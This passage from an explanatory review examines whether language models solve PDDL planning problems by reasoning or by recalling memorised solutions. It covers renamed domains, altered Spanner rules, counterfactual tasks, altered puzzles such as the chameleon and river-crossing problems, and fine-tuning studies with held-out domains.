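GPT-4o fell from 76 per cent on the costumed version to 35 per cent on the anonymised one. This gap is more informative than the similarity between the costumed and original results, because it shows how much GPT-4o benefited from names that made sense. Both sets of names were new to GPT-4o and the rules were the same, so the loss of memorised text cannot explain the fall.

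Mystery Blocksworld removed both the familiar wording and the helpful meanings, but the reworded versions here test the two separately. Across these seven domains, removing the familiar wording made no difference on average, and the entire drop came when the names also lost their meaning. A model that fails when the names are meaningless may therefore have been using its knowledge of the world rather than a memorised solution. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The same rough calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 82 points for the gap.

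Meaningful names could help by indicating how objects are likely to behave. They may also lead the model to recall a similar problem, so the gap is compatible with recall by analogy. Finally, they make copying errors less likely. GPT-4o had to carry each name unchanged from the domain file through the description and the pseudocode into the program, and confusing `predicate_3` with `predicate_4` once could ruin an otherwise correct program. Stein and colleagues adjusted the prompts for the anonymised versions to stress keeping the exact names.

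Object names sometimes contain information that the model should not need. Several of GPT-4o's successful programs for the original Miconic used names such as `f1-b0` to work out which floors shared a building. These programs would fail if the floors had other names, even though the facts about which floor is above which contain the same information. Anonymising the objects removes this shortcut along with the meanings of the words.

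GPT-4o sometimes succeeded without this help. In Delivery, Gripper, Hiking and Miconic, at least one of the three anonymised runs produced a program that solved every test instance, so the 35 per cent average partly reflects inconsistency between runs. In Ferry and Heavy, the best anonymised runs solved only 2 and 0 per cent of test instances, respectively.

Stein and colleagues tested the renamed versions only with GPT-4o, an old model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 95 per cent on the seven original domains with the same settings. The results on the renamed versions may therefore not tell us much about how today's models respond to meaningless names.

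### When meaningless symbols did no harm

Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, found that meaningless symbols sometimes improved the results. They used ten domains from the 2023 competition, with 90 test instances each, and asked for two kinds of Python program. One was a heuristic to guide a search, and the other was a policy that chooses the next action given the current state and the list of applicable actions. Running a policy repeatedly produces a plan.

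The prompts contained either the ordinary names or symbols such as `p1`, `a1` and `o1`. The table shows how many instances the programs solved:

| Domain (90 instances each) | Policies, ordinary → symbols | Heuristics, ordinary → symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 → 1 | 33 → 33 |
| Childsnack | 11 → 12 | 15 → 24 |
| Ferry | 90 → 90 | 59 → 61 |
| Floortile | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Miconic | 90 → 90 | 63 → 70 |
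| Rovers | 12 → 46 | 32 → 34 |
| Satellite | 90 → 6 | 60 → 48 |
| Sokoban | 0 → 0 | 32 → 30 |
| Spanner | 90 → 90 | 46 → 63 |
| Transport | 90 → 89 | 55 → 42 |
| Total (of 900) | 563 → 424 | 397 → 406 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this in their workshop slides as performance that "does not degrade significantly". That is fair for the heuristics, whose total rose slightly, but too generous for the policies, which solved 139 fewer instances. Nearly all of the policies' losses came from Blocksworld and Satellite, a domain in which satellites turn towards targets and photograph them. Even so, the perfect scores in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner without meaningful names are very different from what Silver and colleagues found.

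Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the programs. Silver and colleagues averaged over all ten conversations, including the failures. Chen and colleagues asked each of three models for ten programs and kept the one that did best on ten small training problems. If each program has a probability *p* of being correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* programs is correct is

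1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each program independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 96 per cent. Removing the names could therefore cut a model's success rate from 90 to 10 per cent and hardly affect the score of its best program. The best of 30 shows whether a model can find a strategy at all, but the average is needed to measure how reliably it finds one. Stein and colleagues' anonymised results show the same effect on a smaller scale, with an average of 35 per cent over all runs and 62 per cent when only the best run in each domain is counted.

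Chen and colleagues also used newer models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length before answering. With ordinary names, the chosen policies for Miconic, Spanner and Transport came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote each in under five seconds. When symbols replaced the names, the chosen policies came from the other two models and took between one and seven minutes to write. Longer reasoning may have made up for the missing names. However, the selection also favoured programs that ran fast, so Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have written correct policies that were not chosen.

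A policy's task is also easier than that of a program that must output a complete plan. The policy receives the applicable actions at every step, and if it returns anything else, Chen and colleagues' system picks an applicable action at random. A flawed policy can therefore reach the goal by chance. This may have contributed to the improvement in Rovers, where the policy written from symbols solved more instances but produced much worse plans. It is unlikely to explain the result in Spanner, where a worker cannot go back and so fails after walking past too many spanners.

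Chen and colleagues suggest that their findings challenge the view that models rely on the meanings of words and memorise solutions. The perfect scores are evidence against recall of wording, but weaker evidence against recall of strategy, because a model might recognise Ferry from its structure alone. The Blocksworld result fits that explanation poorly. Blocksworld is the best-known of the ten domains and should be among the easiest to recognise, yet the chosen policy solved only one instance when the names were removed. Either none of the 30 programs contained the usual strategy, or one did but the small training problems were not enough to identify it.

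### Programs proved correct for every instance

All these scores depend on a finite set of test instances, so a program can pass them without being correct in general. Stein and colleagues had checked the programs with perfect scores by hand and concluded that they would solve any instance the generators could produce. In September 2026, some of the same researchers replaced this manual check with formal proof. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write both the programs and the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof.

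A converter first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. The model then writes a function, solve, that takes a starting state *s* and a goal *g* and returns a plan. Finally, it has to prove that for every *s* and *g*:

Valid(*s*, *g*) ⟹ solve(*s*, *g*) is applicable from *s* and leads to a state that satisfies *g*

The researchers define which instances are valid. In Spanner, for example, the locations must form a one-way chain, all the nuts must start loose, and there must be at least as many spanners as nuts. Without such conditions the theorem would be false, because some instances have no solution.

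In the Spanner program, the worker picks up every usable spanner at each location, walks on until there is nowhere further to go, and then tightens the nuts one by one. In outline, the program is correct because the worker passes every spanner on the way and so arrives with *k* usable spanners for *n* loose nuts, where *k* ≥ *n*. Tightening a nut reduces both numbers by one, so a usable spanner always remains for the next nut. For the formal proof, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 46 definitions, lemmas and theorems over 36 exchanges that included Lean's error messages.

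The model produced accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains. It wrote seven of them whole, with a few rounds of correction, and the other five lemma by lemma. Producing a program and its proof took from 9 minutes for Heavy to 54 minutes for Rovers. In the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every easy and medium instance from the 2023 competition, but the model failed to prove it correct. The researchers checked that the model had not altered the theorem or added assumptions of its own. Pereira and colleagues used a similar approach to prove heuristics admissible, including in domains they had invented.

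A proof rules out programs that only work on their test instances. The Lean version also removes some of the hidden shortcuts in earlier programs by representing objects as numbers, so a Miconic program can no longer infer a floor's building from its name. The guarantee covers only valid instances, so it would not cover a Spanner problem with nuts scattered along the corridor.

We cannot tell from the proof where the strategy came from. If we replace the names in a correct Ferry program and its proof, we get a correct program and proof for the squirrel story, whether the model derived the strategy or remembered it. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the strategies by taking the pseudocode from the earlier pipeline, correcting it where necessary, and giving it to GPT-5.6 Sol to implement.

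The proofs are better evidence about a different ability. GPT-5.6 Sol met Kambhampati's standard for reasoning by proving 12 strategies correct. It had considerable help, since the researchers also supplied facts that stay true throughout any plan, and a separate program generated lemmas about what each action changes. But the model still had to work out why each strategy never gets stuck, which it could not do just by remembering that the strategy works.

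## Known domains with altered rules

Renaming the elements of a familiar domain doesn't change the strategy that solves it, so a model can still succeed by recalling that strategy. Changing a rule can make the strategy fail, but only if the experimenter chooses a suitable rule. The Spanner domain shows how easy it is to choose an unsuitable one.

### Two changes to Spanner

In a small Spanner instance, a worker walks from a shed through locations 1 and 2 to a gate and cannot turn back. There is one single-use spanner at each numbered location, and there are two loose nuts at the gate. In the usual seven-action plan, the worker collects both spanners on the way.

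Change A makes spanners reusable. The experimenter deletes the effect by which tightening a nut makes the spanner unusable. Change B lets the worker walk both ways but hold only one spanner, which the worker discards after use. This requires return paths in the instance file, a new precondition for picking up a spanner (the hand must be empty), and new effects that fill and empty the hand. These are shortest plans under each set of rules:

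| Step | Original rules | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to location 1 | Walk to location 1 | Walk to location 1 |
| 2 | Pick up spanner 1 | Pick up spanner 1 | Pick up spanner 1 |
| 3 | Walk to location 2 | Walk to location 2 | Walk to location 2 |
| 4 | Pick up spanner 2 | Walk to the gate | Walk to the gate |
| 5 | Walk to the gate | Tighten nut 1 | Tighten nut 1 |
| 6 | Tighten nut 1 | Tighten nut 2 | Walk back to location 2 |
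| 7 | Tighten nut 2 | | Pick up spanner 2 |
| 8 | | | Walk to the gate |
| 9 | | | Tighten nut 2 |

Under change A, the old seven-action plan still passes the validator, although the worker picks up a spanner that is no longer needed. A model that repeated the old plan would score as well as one that applied the new rule, so checking validity alone cannot detect recall. Asking for a shortest plan would help, because picking up the extra spanner would then count as a mistake.

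Under change B, the old plan fails at its fourth action, when the worker tries to pick up a second spanner while still holding the first. A valid plan needs at least nine actions: three walks to reach the gate, at least two more to fetch the other spanner, two pickups and two tightenings.

Change A belongs to a class of changes that can never break an old plan. These changes only remove preconditions, remove delete effects or insert add effects. If pre′, del′ and add′ are the new versions, then pre′(*a*) ⊆ pre(*a*), del′(*a*) ⊆ del(*a*) and add(*a*) ⊆ add′(*a*) for every action *a*. When the new state *s*′ contains every fact in the old state *s*, any action that was applicable in *s* is also applicable in *s*′, and

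(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) ⊆ (*s*′ \ del′(*a*)) ∪ add′(*a*)

If the altered rules only remove preconditions, remove delete effects or add new add effects, each state along an old plan still contains every old fact, so the plan still reaches the goal. To break an old plan by changing the actions, an experimenter has to add a precondition, add a delete effect or remove an add effect. Even then the usual plan may still work, so it is worth running it through VAL under the new rules before testing any model.

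A model's errors, as well as its score, can help identify recall. If a plan fails under the new rules, VAL can check it again with the original domain and instance files. A plan that passes this second check would have solved the original problem, which suggests that the model recalled the old solution. The trained model that answered renamed problems with ordinary Blocksworld actions made a similar error. Passing the second check doesn't prove recall, because a solver who had never seen Spanner could also overlook the new rule and try to collect both spanners. But it does distinguish these failures from those of a model that loses track of where the worker is.

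Change B needs both the one-spanner limit and the two-way path. If the path stayed one-way, a worker who could hold only one spanner could tighten only one nut, and the instance would have no solution. But with both changes, a model could replace the Spanner routine with one recalled from Ferry, which is solved by carrying things one at a time. It would still have to notice that the new rule calls for a different method, which is more than a renamed domain requires. The test is also of little use for a model that cannot solve the original domain, and GPT-4o often could not solve Spanner, with or without the squirrel.

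### Counterfactual tasks in 2023

*Reasoning or Reciting?* used rule changes to systematically test GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and Google's PaLM 2 on 11 tasks. Each task had a default version, with the usual conditions, and at least one counterfactual version, with different conditions. The general procedure stayed the same, so the researchers expected a model that had learned it to do about equally well on both.

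The chess task resembles plan validation, although none of the tasks was a planning problem in PDDL. The model reads the first four moves of a game and decides whether they are all legal. In the counterfactual version, the knights and bishops swap their starting squares. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when told to think step by step, with accuracy on the comprehension check in the last column.

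| Task | Change | Default | Counterfactual | Check after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 16 instead of 10 | 98% | 74% | 100% |
| Predict a Python program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge a chess opening | Knights and bishops swap | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set in a card game | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

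Half of the 400 chess openings were legal, so GPT-4's 54 per cent accuracy was barely better than guessing. GPT-4 always answered correctly when the comprehension check asked where the knights and bishops start. It knew the new arrangement but could not work out whether a few moves from it were legal.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on the Python task fell from 54 to 11 per cent when list indices started at 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on the check also fell, from 94 to 26 per cent, so it usually failed to interpret the indices that way.

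Some of the drops could occur because the altered tasks are harder. The researchers concede that addition in an unusual base may be more difficult, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. The comparison between bases is partial evidence against this explanation. GPT-4 did much better in base 16 than in base 9, even though base 16 requires six extra digits, written as letters. Base 16 is common in computing and base 9 is rare, so familiarity explains this result better than difficulty does. But including 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39 to 88 per cent. GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of the procedure after seeing examples, which fits the researchers' view that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

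Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar change to chess on a small network they had trained only on ordinary positions. In 959 starting positions with the back-row pieces rearranged, 96 per cent of its first moves were legal. However, the pawns were in their usual places, so an ordinary opening pawn move was still legal and, as with change A, the old solution often still worked. A set of strange boards with up to 15 white knights is more informative. The rules the network had learned carried over to these boards, but its ability to choose good moves did not. 90 per cent of its moves were legal, but only 2 per cent matched the first choice of Stockfish, a leading chess program, compared with 56 per cent on ordinary positions.

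### Tests on PDDL domains

Few experiments have changed the rules of a PDDL domain and then tested language models on it directly. The closest is CoPE, a benchmark that Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. They wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for Blocksworld, paired each with a suitable problem, and used VAL to check the plans against a correct PDDL version of the constrained problem. They did the same for a domain in which an agent searches a house for a coin.

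In one of their examples, red sits on blue, yellow stands beside them, and the goal is to reverse the stack. The usual plan unstacks red, puts it down, picks up blue and stacks it on red. All four kinds of constraint break this plan:

| Constraint | What it changes | What happens to the usual plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three blocks start on the table | Starting state | Fails at the first action | 2 actions |
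| All three blocks must end on the table | Goal | Misses the goal | 2 actions |
| Whenever red moves, yellow must move next | Allowed actions | Breaks the constraint at the third action | 6 actions |
| No stack may ever be higher than one block | Allowed states | Breaks the constraint at the last action | None exists |

Constraints on actions and states alter the domain in the sense used here, while the other two kinds change only the instance. Huang and colleagues tested four reasoning models on four collections of problems and found that adding a one-sentence constraint typically halved performance. This result pools all four kinds of constraint.

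A constraint on actions or states can only remove plans, so it can lengthen the shortest plan but cannot shorten it. Some of the lost performance may come from longer plans, and some from problems that the constraint has made unsolvable.

Huang and colleagues also had the models translate each problem into a formal language such as PDDL, so that a separate program could find the plan. Longer plans don't give the model more work in this setting, but performance still fell sharply when constraints were added. The translation may have become harder. To express that yellow must move immediately after red, the model has to invent a fact that records the obligation and write it into the actions. The researchers confirm earlier findings that translating works better than planning directly on larger problems and with changed vocabulary, but report that constraints cancel much of this advantage. Constraints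 therefore seem to cause difficulties that changes in vocabulary don't. Rechecking the failed plans without the constraint would show how many of them were the usual solution.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, did not alter the rules of their domains, but their method would suit an altered one. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics for ten domains from the 2023 competition to guide hill climbing, a procedure that always moves to a state with a lower value and never goes back. A heuristic is direct if hill climbing can never get stuck. This means that every state it can reach before the goal has a neighbour with a lower value, and every such neighbour is either the goal or a state from which the goal is still reachable.

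A program checked each heuristic on training instances. When it found a state that violated the property, it returned that state to the model, which wrote a new heuristic. The model needed 3.4 attempts per domain on average. With the final heuristics, hill climbing solved 623 of 900 test instances, averaged over three runs. A conventional search guided by the best of 25 heuristics from the same model solved 573. The test instances were mostly much larger than the training ones, and hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 attempts. The strategies carried over to larger problems, but the domains kept their published rules, so the model could have recalled the strategies.

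The same procedure could also be applied to change B. A natural heuristic for ordinary Spanner adds up the loose nuts, the spanners still to collect and the walks left to the gate, and gives an infinite value if too few spanners lie ahead. In the small instance, it starts at 7 and falls by one with each action. Under change B, hill climbing with this heuristic gets stuck at location 2, where the value is 4. The worker cannot pick up the second spanner, walking on gives an infinite value because a needed spanner is then behind, and walking back gives 5. The checker would return this state to the model, which could then repair a heuristic it had recalled. To test for recall, an experimenter should therefore look at the first heuristic, before any feedback. The number of further attempts would measure how readily the model adapts. In ordinary Spanner, Pereira and colleagues needed only four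 attempts over three runs.

### Altered puzzles

Direct tests on PDDL domains are scarce, so much of the evidence about altered rules comes from famous puzzles. Many of these have the same elements as planning problems, and their solutions are even more widely published.

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed such a test in 1998, with variants of the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat that holds two. In one variant, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) gave these variants to models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview solved seven, GPT-4 solved three, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Ultra solved none. The models also did badly on other puzzles with changed starting states, such as the Tower of Hanoi with the disks scattered over the pegs.

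Small changes can also make a puzzle impossible. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) asked models to take growing numbers of pairs across a river in a boat for three, and found that they always failed with more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that those puzzles have no solution, because with a boat for *k* people, where *k* is at most three, the puzzle can be solved only for up to 2*k* − 1 pairs. A classical planner can catch such mistakes before the test, at least when the problem is small enough to search completely.

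Newer models handle some altered puzzles fairly well. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, includes a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. The traveller weighs 60 kg and the raft can carry 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage 1 kg, and a 1 kg dove provides 5 kg of lift when the traveller holds it. The usual solution takes seven crossings, but this version needs only three. The traveller takes the wolf, the cabbage and the dove across, at an effective weight of 67 kg, returns alone and fetches the goat. An answer of seven crossings would be easy to spot and would suggest that the model had recalled the usual solution. Four leading models from the first half of 2026 scored 0.80 out of 1 on average, with partial credit, though this is only one puzzle.

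Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, dealt with the problem of added difficulty by slightly editing each of 97 well-known puzzles to make its answer obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3, and no two of the starting numbers differ by a multiple of 3. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon.

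The last column of this table counts wrong answers that reproduced the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly. A dash means the model's answers often lacked the reasoning needed to judge this.

| Model | Original puzzles | Easier versions | Old solution reproduced (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 31 |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% | – |
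| o3 | 88% | 74% | – |

Harder reasoning cannot explain these drops, and the copied solutions point to recall. Recall also appeared in some correct answers, where accuracy alone would not reveal it. On the easier chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned that purple and yellow could pair up.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of error using 149 variants of 25 puzzles, and called it phantom recall. Detecting it in prose takes judgement. Malek and colleagues used four human annotators, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built an automatic classifier of reasoning errors that agreed with people only 71 per cent of the time. In a PDDL domain, VAL can check exactly whether a plan follows the old rules, which is a good reason to run more of these tests there.

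If an altered puzzle differs from a famous one by two characters, a model might reasonably treat the difference as a typing error and answer the famous version. *Reasoning or Reciting?* avoided this problem in its counterfactual card game by stating in the prompt that the rule differed from the original. Adding a similar statement to the easier puzzles would show how many of the errors came from misreading the user's intention.

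### Separating difficulty from interference

Making a problem easier is not always possible, and a rule that breaks the usual plan often makes the new one longer. A rough calculation can sometimes show how much the extra length matters. If a model gets each action right 95 per cent of the time, independently, it will complete a seven-action plan 70 per cent of the time and a nine-action plan 63 per cent of the time. A fall to 10 per cent under change B would need another explanation. In longer plans, the same error rate can cause large losses. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit method for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, and shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not help. The pattern of failures fitted an accumulation of small random errors better than a breakdown of reasoning.

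Experimenters can separate the effect of harder rules from the effect of memory more directly by changing the names as well as the rules. They test four versions of each problem, combining original or altered rules with familiar or neutral names. Neutral names should not prompt the model to recall the old solution, so the drop in performance when the rules change under neutral names estimates how much harder the new rules are. A larger drop under familiar names suggests that memory also contributes.

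The following figures are invented. With familiar names, the two models look identical.

| | Model 1, familiar names | Model 1, neutral names | Model 2, familiar names | Model 2, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 90% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Altered rules | 60% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Drop | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points | 5 points |

The new rules lower model 1's score by the same amount under either set of names, so added difficulty explains the whole drop. For model 2, the new rules are only slightly harder in themselves, and reliance on memorised solutions accounts for the other 25 points of the drop.

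To see what those 25 points contain, let *p* be the success rate without any of these effects. Unfamiliar names cost *c*, and the new rules cost *d* through added difficulty. With familiar names, memory adds *b* under the original rules and takes away *i* under the altered ones, which is the interference. The four success rates are then:

| | Familiar names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | *p* + *b* | *p* − *c* |
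| Altered rules | *p* − *d* − *i* | *p* − *d* − *c* |

The drop in score is *b* + *d* + *i* with familiar names and *d* with neutral ones. The difference between the drops is *b* + *i*, the lost benefit of memorisation plus the interference it causes. Added difficulty (*d*) and the cost of unfamiliar names (*c*) cancel out. Under the altered rules, scores are *i* − *c* higher with neutral names than with familiar ones. If that difference is positive, interference must be at least that large, provided that the new names do not make the problem easier. These calculations assume that the effects are additive, which becomes unreliable when scores are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

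Malek and colleagues filled three of the four cells. For 64 of their easier puzzles, they had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a version of each with the same logic but a different story, then checked and edited the results. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easier, familiar story | Easier, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
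| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new story, so the familiar wording was interfering with their answers. For o3 the gain was only 5 points, or about three puzzles, and the rewriting may have made some puzzles clearer. The comparison did not include the original puzzles with a new story, so we cannot tell how much the models' success on the originals depended on memory.

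Added difficulty is still a problem in recent work. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover real and altered scientific laws from data. With four observations per task, nine models found on average 59 per cent of the real laws in its historical set and none of the altered ones. In a second set, the average fell from 21 per cent for real laws to 9 per cent for altered ones. The paper suggests that familiar laws kept the models from accepting the altered ones, which would explain why the average fell further in the historical set. But it notes that four observations are often enough to fit the original laws and not the altered ones. A model that recognises a law already knows its form and only has to fit the numbers, so the altered tasks may just have needed more data.

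For Spanner, a sensible new story would probably be better than meaningless names, which lowered GPT-4o's performance far more on average. But even good neutral names may not prevent a model from recognising the domain. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways, including as a number grid in which every line adds up to 15. The models played about as well as before, and their reasoning showed that they often identified the game from its rules. If a model recognises Spanner behind the new names, memory can help or interfere in the neutral column too, and the difference between the two drops will understate memory's effect.

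## Domains held out of a known training set

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of secret commercial training data by doing some of the training themselves. They take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples they choose. If they choose examples from ten domains and leave out two others, they know the fine-tuning taught the model nothing directly about those two.

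A held-out domain may still have appeared in the general text used to pretrain the model, so success on it is hard to interpret. Failure is easier to interpret than in a renaming experiment, because the names are ordinary and any earlier exposure to the domain should have helped. However, fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks can damage a model's existing abilities, so a complete test would also measure the model's score on the held-out domain before fine-tuning.

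### Ten domains in training, two left out

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model. They used 40,000 examples, 4,000 from each of ten competition domains, and kept a fifth for validation. Each example contained a domain file, an instance and a valid plan found by Probe, a classical planner. They removed duplicates, but presumably not instances that differed only in their object labels.

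After three passes through the data, the model solved 82.9 per cent of 1,000 new instances from the ten domains. It solved none of the 250 instances of Rover, a domain about planetary vehicles, and none of the 250 instances of Briefcase, in which a briefcase carries objects between places.

The failed plans used actions with the right kinds of objects and rarely broke a precondition, but they looped or otherwise got no closer to the goal.

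The failure on Briefcase is more surprising than the failure on Rover. The model solved 99 per cent of instances in Ferry and 84 per cent in Transport, which also involve fetching and carrying. If it had learned a general strategy for such tasks, it should have solved at least a few Briefcase problems. Rover is more like Satellite, since both involve calibrating instruments and taking pictures. The model solved only 16 per cent of Satellite instances after training on thousands of them, so it may have failed on Rover as much because the domain is difficult as because it was new.

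### New names, a new format and a new reward

Belcamino and colleagues trained three variants of the model to find out what it had learned. In one, they gave every example its own set of meaningless names, so that an action called `a_0` in one instance might be `a_4` in the next. They raised the share of anonymised examples from none to all over the course of training, and anonymised the test instances too. In another, they removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans but left the actions unchanged.

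The remaining variant used reinforcement learning, starting from a model that had made one pass through the data in the compact format. For each training instance, the model wrote three plans and VAL checked them. A valid plan scored 1, a well-formed plan that missed the goal scored 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition scored −0.1. Training then made the better plans of each three more likely. Because the reward depended on whether a plan worked, the model no longer had to imitate Probe's solutions. Its success rate on the ten domains rose from 51.9 to about 80 per cent within half a pass through the data, though each full pass took about five times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

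The table gives the percentage of valid plans for each version:

| Domain | Original | Anonymised | Compact plans | Validator as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
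| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Average of the ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase (held out) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the lower averages that the model is highly sensitive to the surface of the text, but each loss comes mostly from one domain. For anonymising, that domain is Maintenance, which is about scheduling checks on aircraft. Without it, the average falls from 81.2 per cent for the original to 79.3 per cent for the anonymised version. For the compact format, the domain is Blocksworld, and without it the average falls from 82.1 to 79.8 per cent.

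The Blocksworld result may also be partly due to when training happened to stop. The original version scored 96 per cent on Blocksworld after one pass through the training data, 50 after two and 90 after three, and the researchers trained each version only once. The names clearly mattered in Maintenance, but giving each example new anonymous names removes both their meaning and their consistency across examples. Using the same meaningless names in every example would have shown which of these the model needed.

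The anonymised variant provides the best evidence of why none of the changes helped on Rover and Briefcase. The names were new in every instance, so it could not recall which names usually follow one another, yet it solved all 100 Blocksworld problems and nearly all those in Ferry and Spanner. It must have worked out each action's role from the domain file. But the training data contained only ten sets of rules, so a model can do well on them by recognising which of the ten it has been given and applying the routine for that domain. Recalling strategies in this way would explain both the high scores on trained domains and the zero on held-out ones.

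The compact format changes only how a plan looks, so there was little reason to expect it to help with a new domain. With the validator's reward, the model no longer has to imitate Probe, but it earned that reward only on the ten training domains, where a separate routine for each is enough. Belcamino and colleagues think the obstacle is the model's size, the number of training domains or how the problems are written, rather than the choice of training signal.

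### How far the result reaches

If the model's true success rate on such instances is *p*, and the instances are independent, the chance of 500 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>. This chance is below 5 per cent if *p* exceeds about 0.6 per cent, so we can be fairly sure the model solves almost no Rover or Briefcase problems of this kind.

We can be much less sure about other domains. If the model could handle a share *q* of all planning domains, it would fail on two randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, which stays above 5 per cent until *q* reaches 78 per cent. Belcamino and colleagues appropriately limit their claim, calling the result strong evidence of a gap "in our setting" rather than a verdict on fine-tuning in general.

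The zero seems unlikely to reflect planning ability lost during fine-tuning, although they report no score for the model before it. When they tried applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it hardly ever earned a reward, even on the training domains, so it probably had little planning ability to lose.

The more serious limitations are that the model is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning taught it to write a plan without first working through the problem. Much larger general-purpose models that reason at length solve instances of newly invented domains, so the result does not establish a limit on language models in general.

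### Legal steps that lead nowhere

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* found the same failure with a larger model and different domains. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 4,000 instances from each of eight domains, written in plain English, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. The model produced valid plans for 99.3 per cent of new instances with plans of similar length, but only 34.8 per cent of those that needed 17 to 32 actions. It produced no valid plans for the two held-out domains, Storage and the Tower of Hanoi.

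The study also measured two halves of a valid plan separately. One is whether every action is legal when its turn comes. The other is whether the plan would reach the goal if preconditions did not matter. These are the results on the held-out domains for three versions of the training:

| Training | Every action legal | Reaches the goal if preconditions are ignored | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1% | 63.5% | 0% |
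| Rules and facts in shuffled order | 75.5% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Shuffled order, with each action's preconditions and effects written out | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The standard model often moved toward the goal by making illegal moves. The version that wrote out preconditions and effects made only legal moves but never reached the goal. Its plans resemble the loops that Belcamino and colleagues saw in Rover and Briefcase. In both studies, the models learned something about reading rules that carried over to new domains, but they did not learn how to choose between legal actions there.

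Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found a similar split within a single domain. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It then solved such problems almost perfectly but failed increasingly often on larger ones. Averaged over three training runs, the versions trained on a classical planner's solutions reached the goal in 59 per cent of six-block problems and 6 per cent of ten-block problems.

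The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal vectors as input, to tell legal actions from illegal ones. The probe still worked well on the larger problems, so the vectors contained information about which actions were legal even when the network's planning failed. A probe cannot show, however, that the network used this information.

The kind of training plan also mattered. Some versions were trained on random sequences of two to five legal actions, with the final state of each sequence as its goal. On problems with six blocks, 72 per cent of their plans contained only legal actions, but none reached the goal. Their training had taught legal moves but had never required looking far ahead. Since these failures occurred in a domain the models knew, poor results on a held-out domain need not be due to its unfamiliar rules alone. The held-out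 instances may require more foresight than the training plans did.

### Going back to the trained actions

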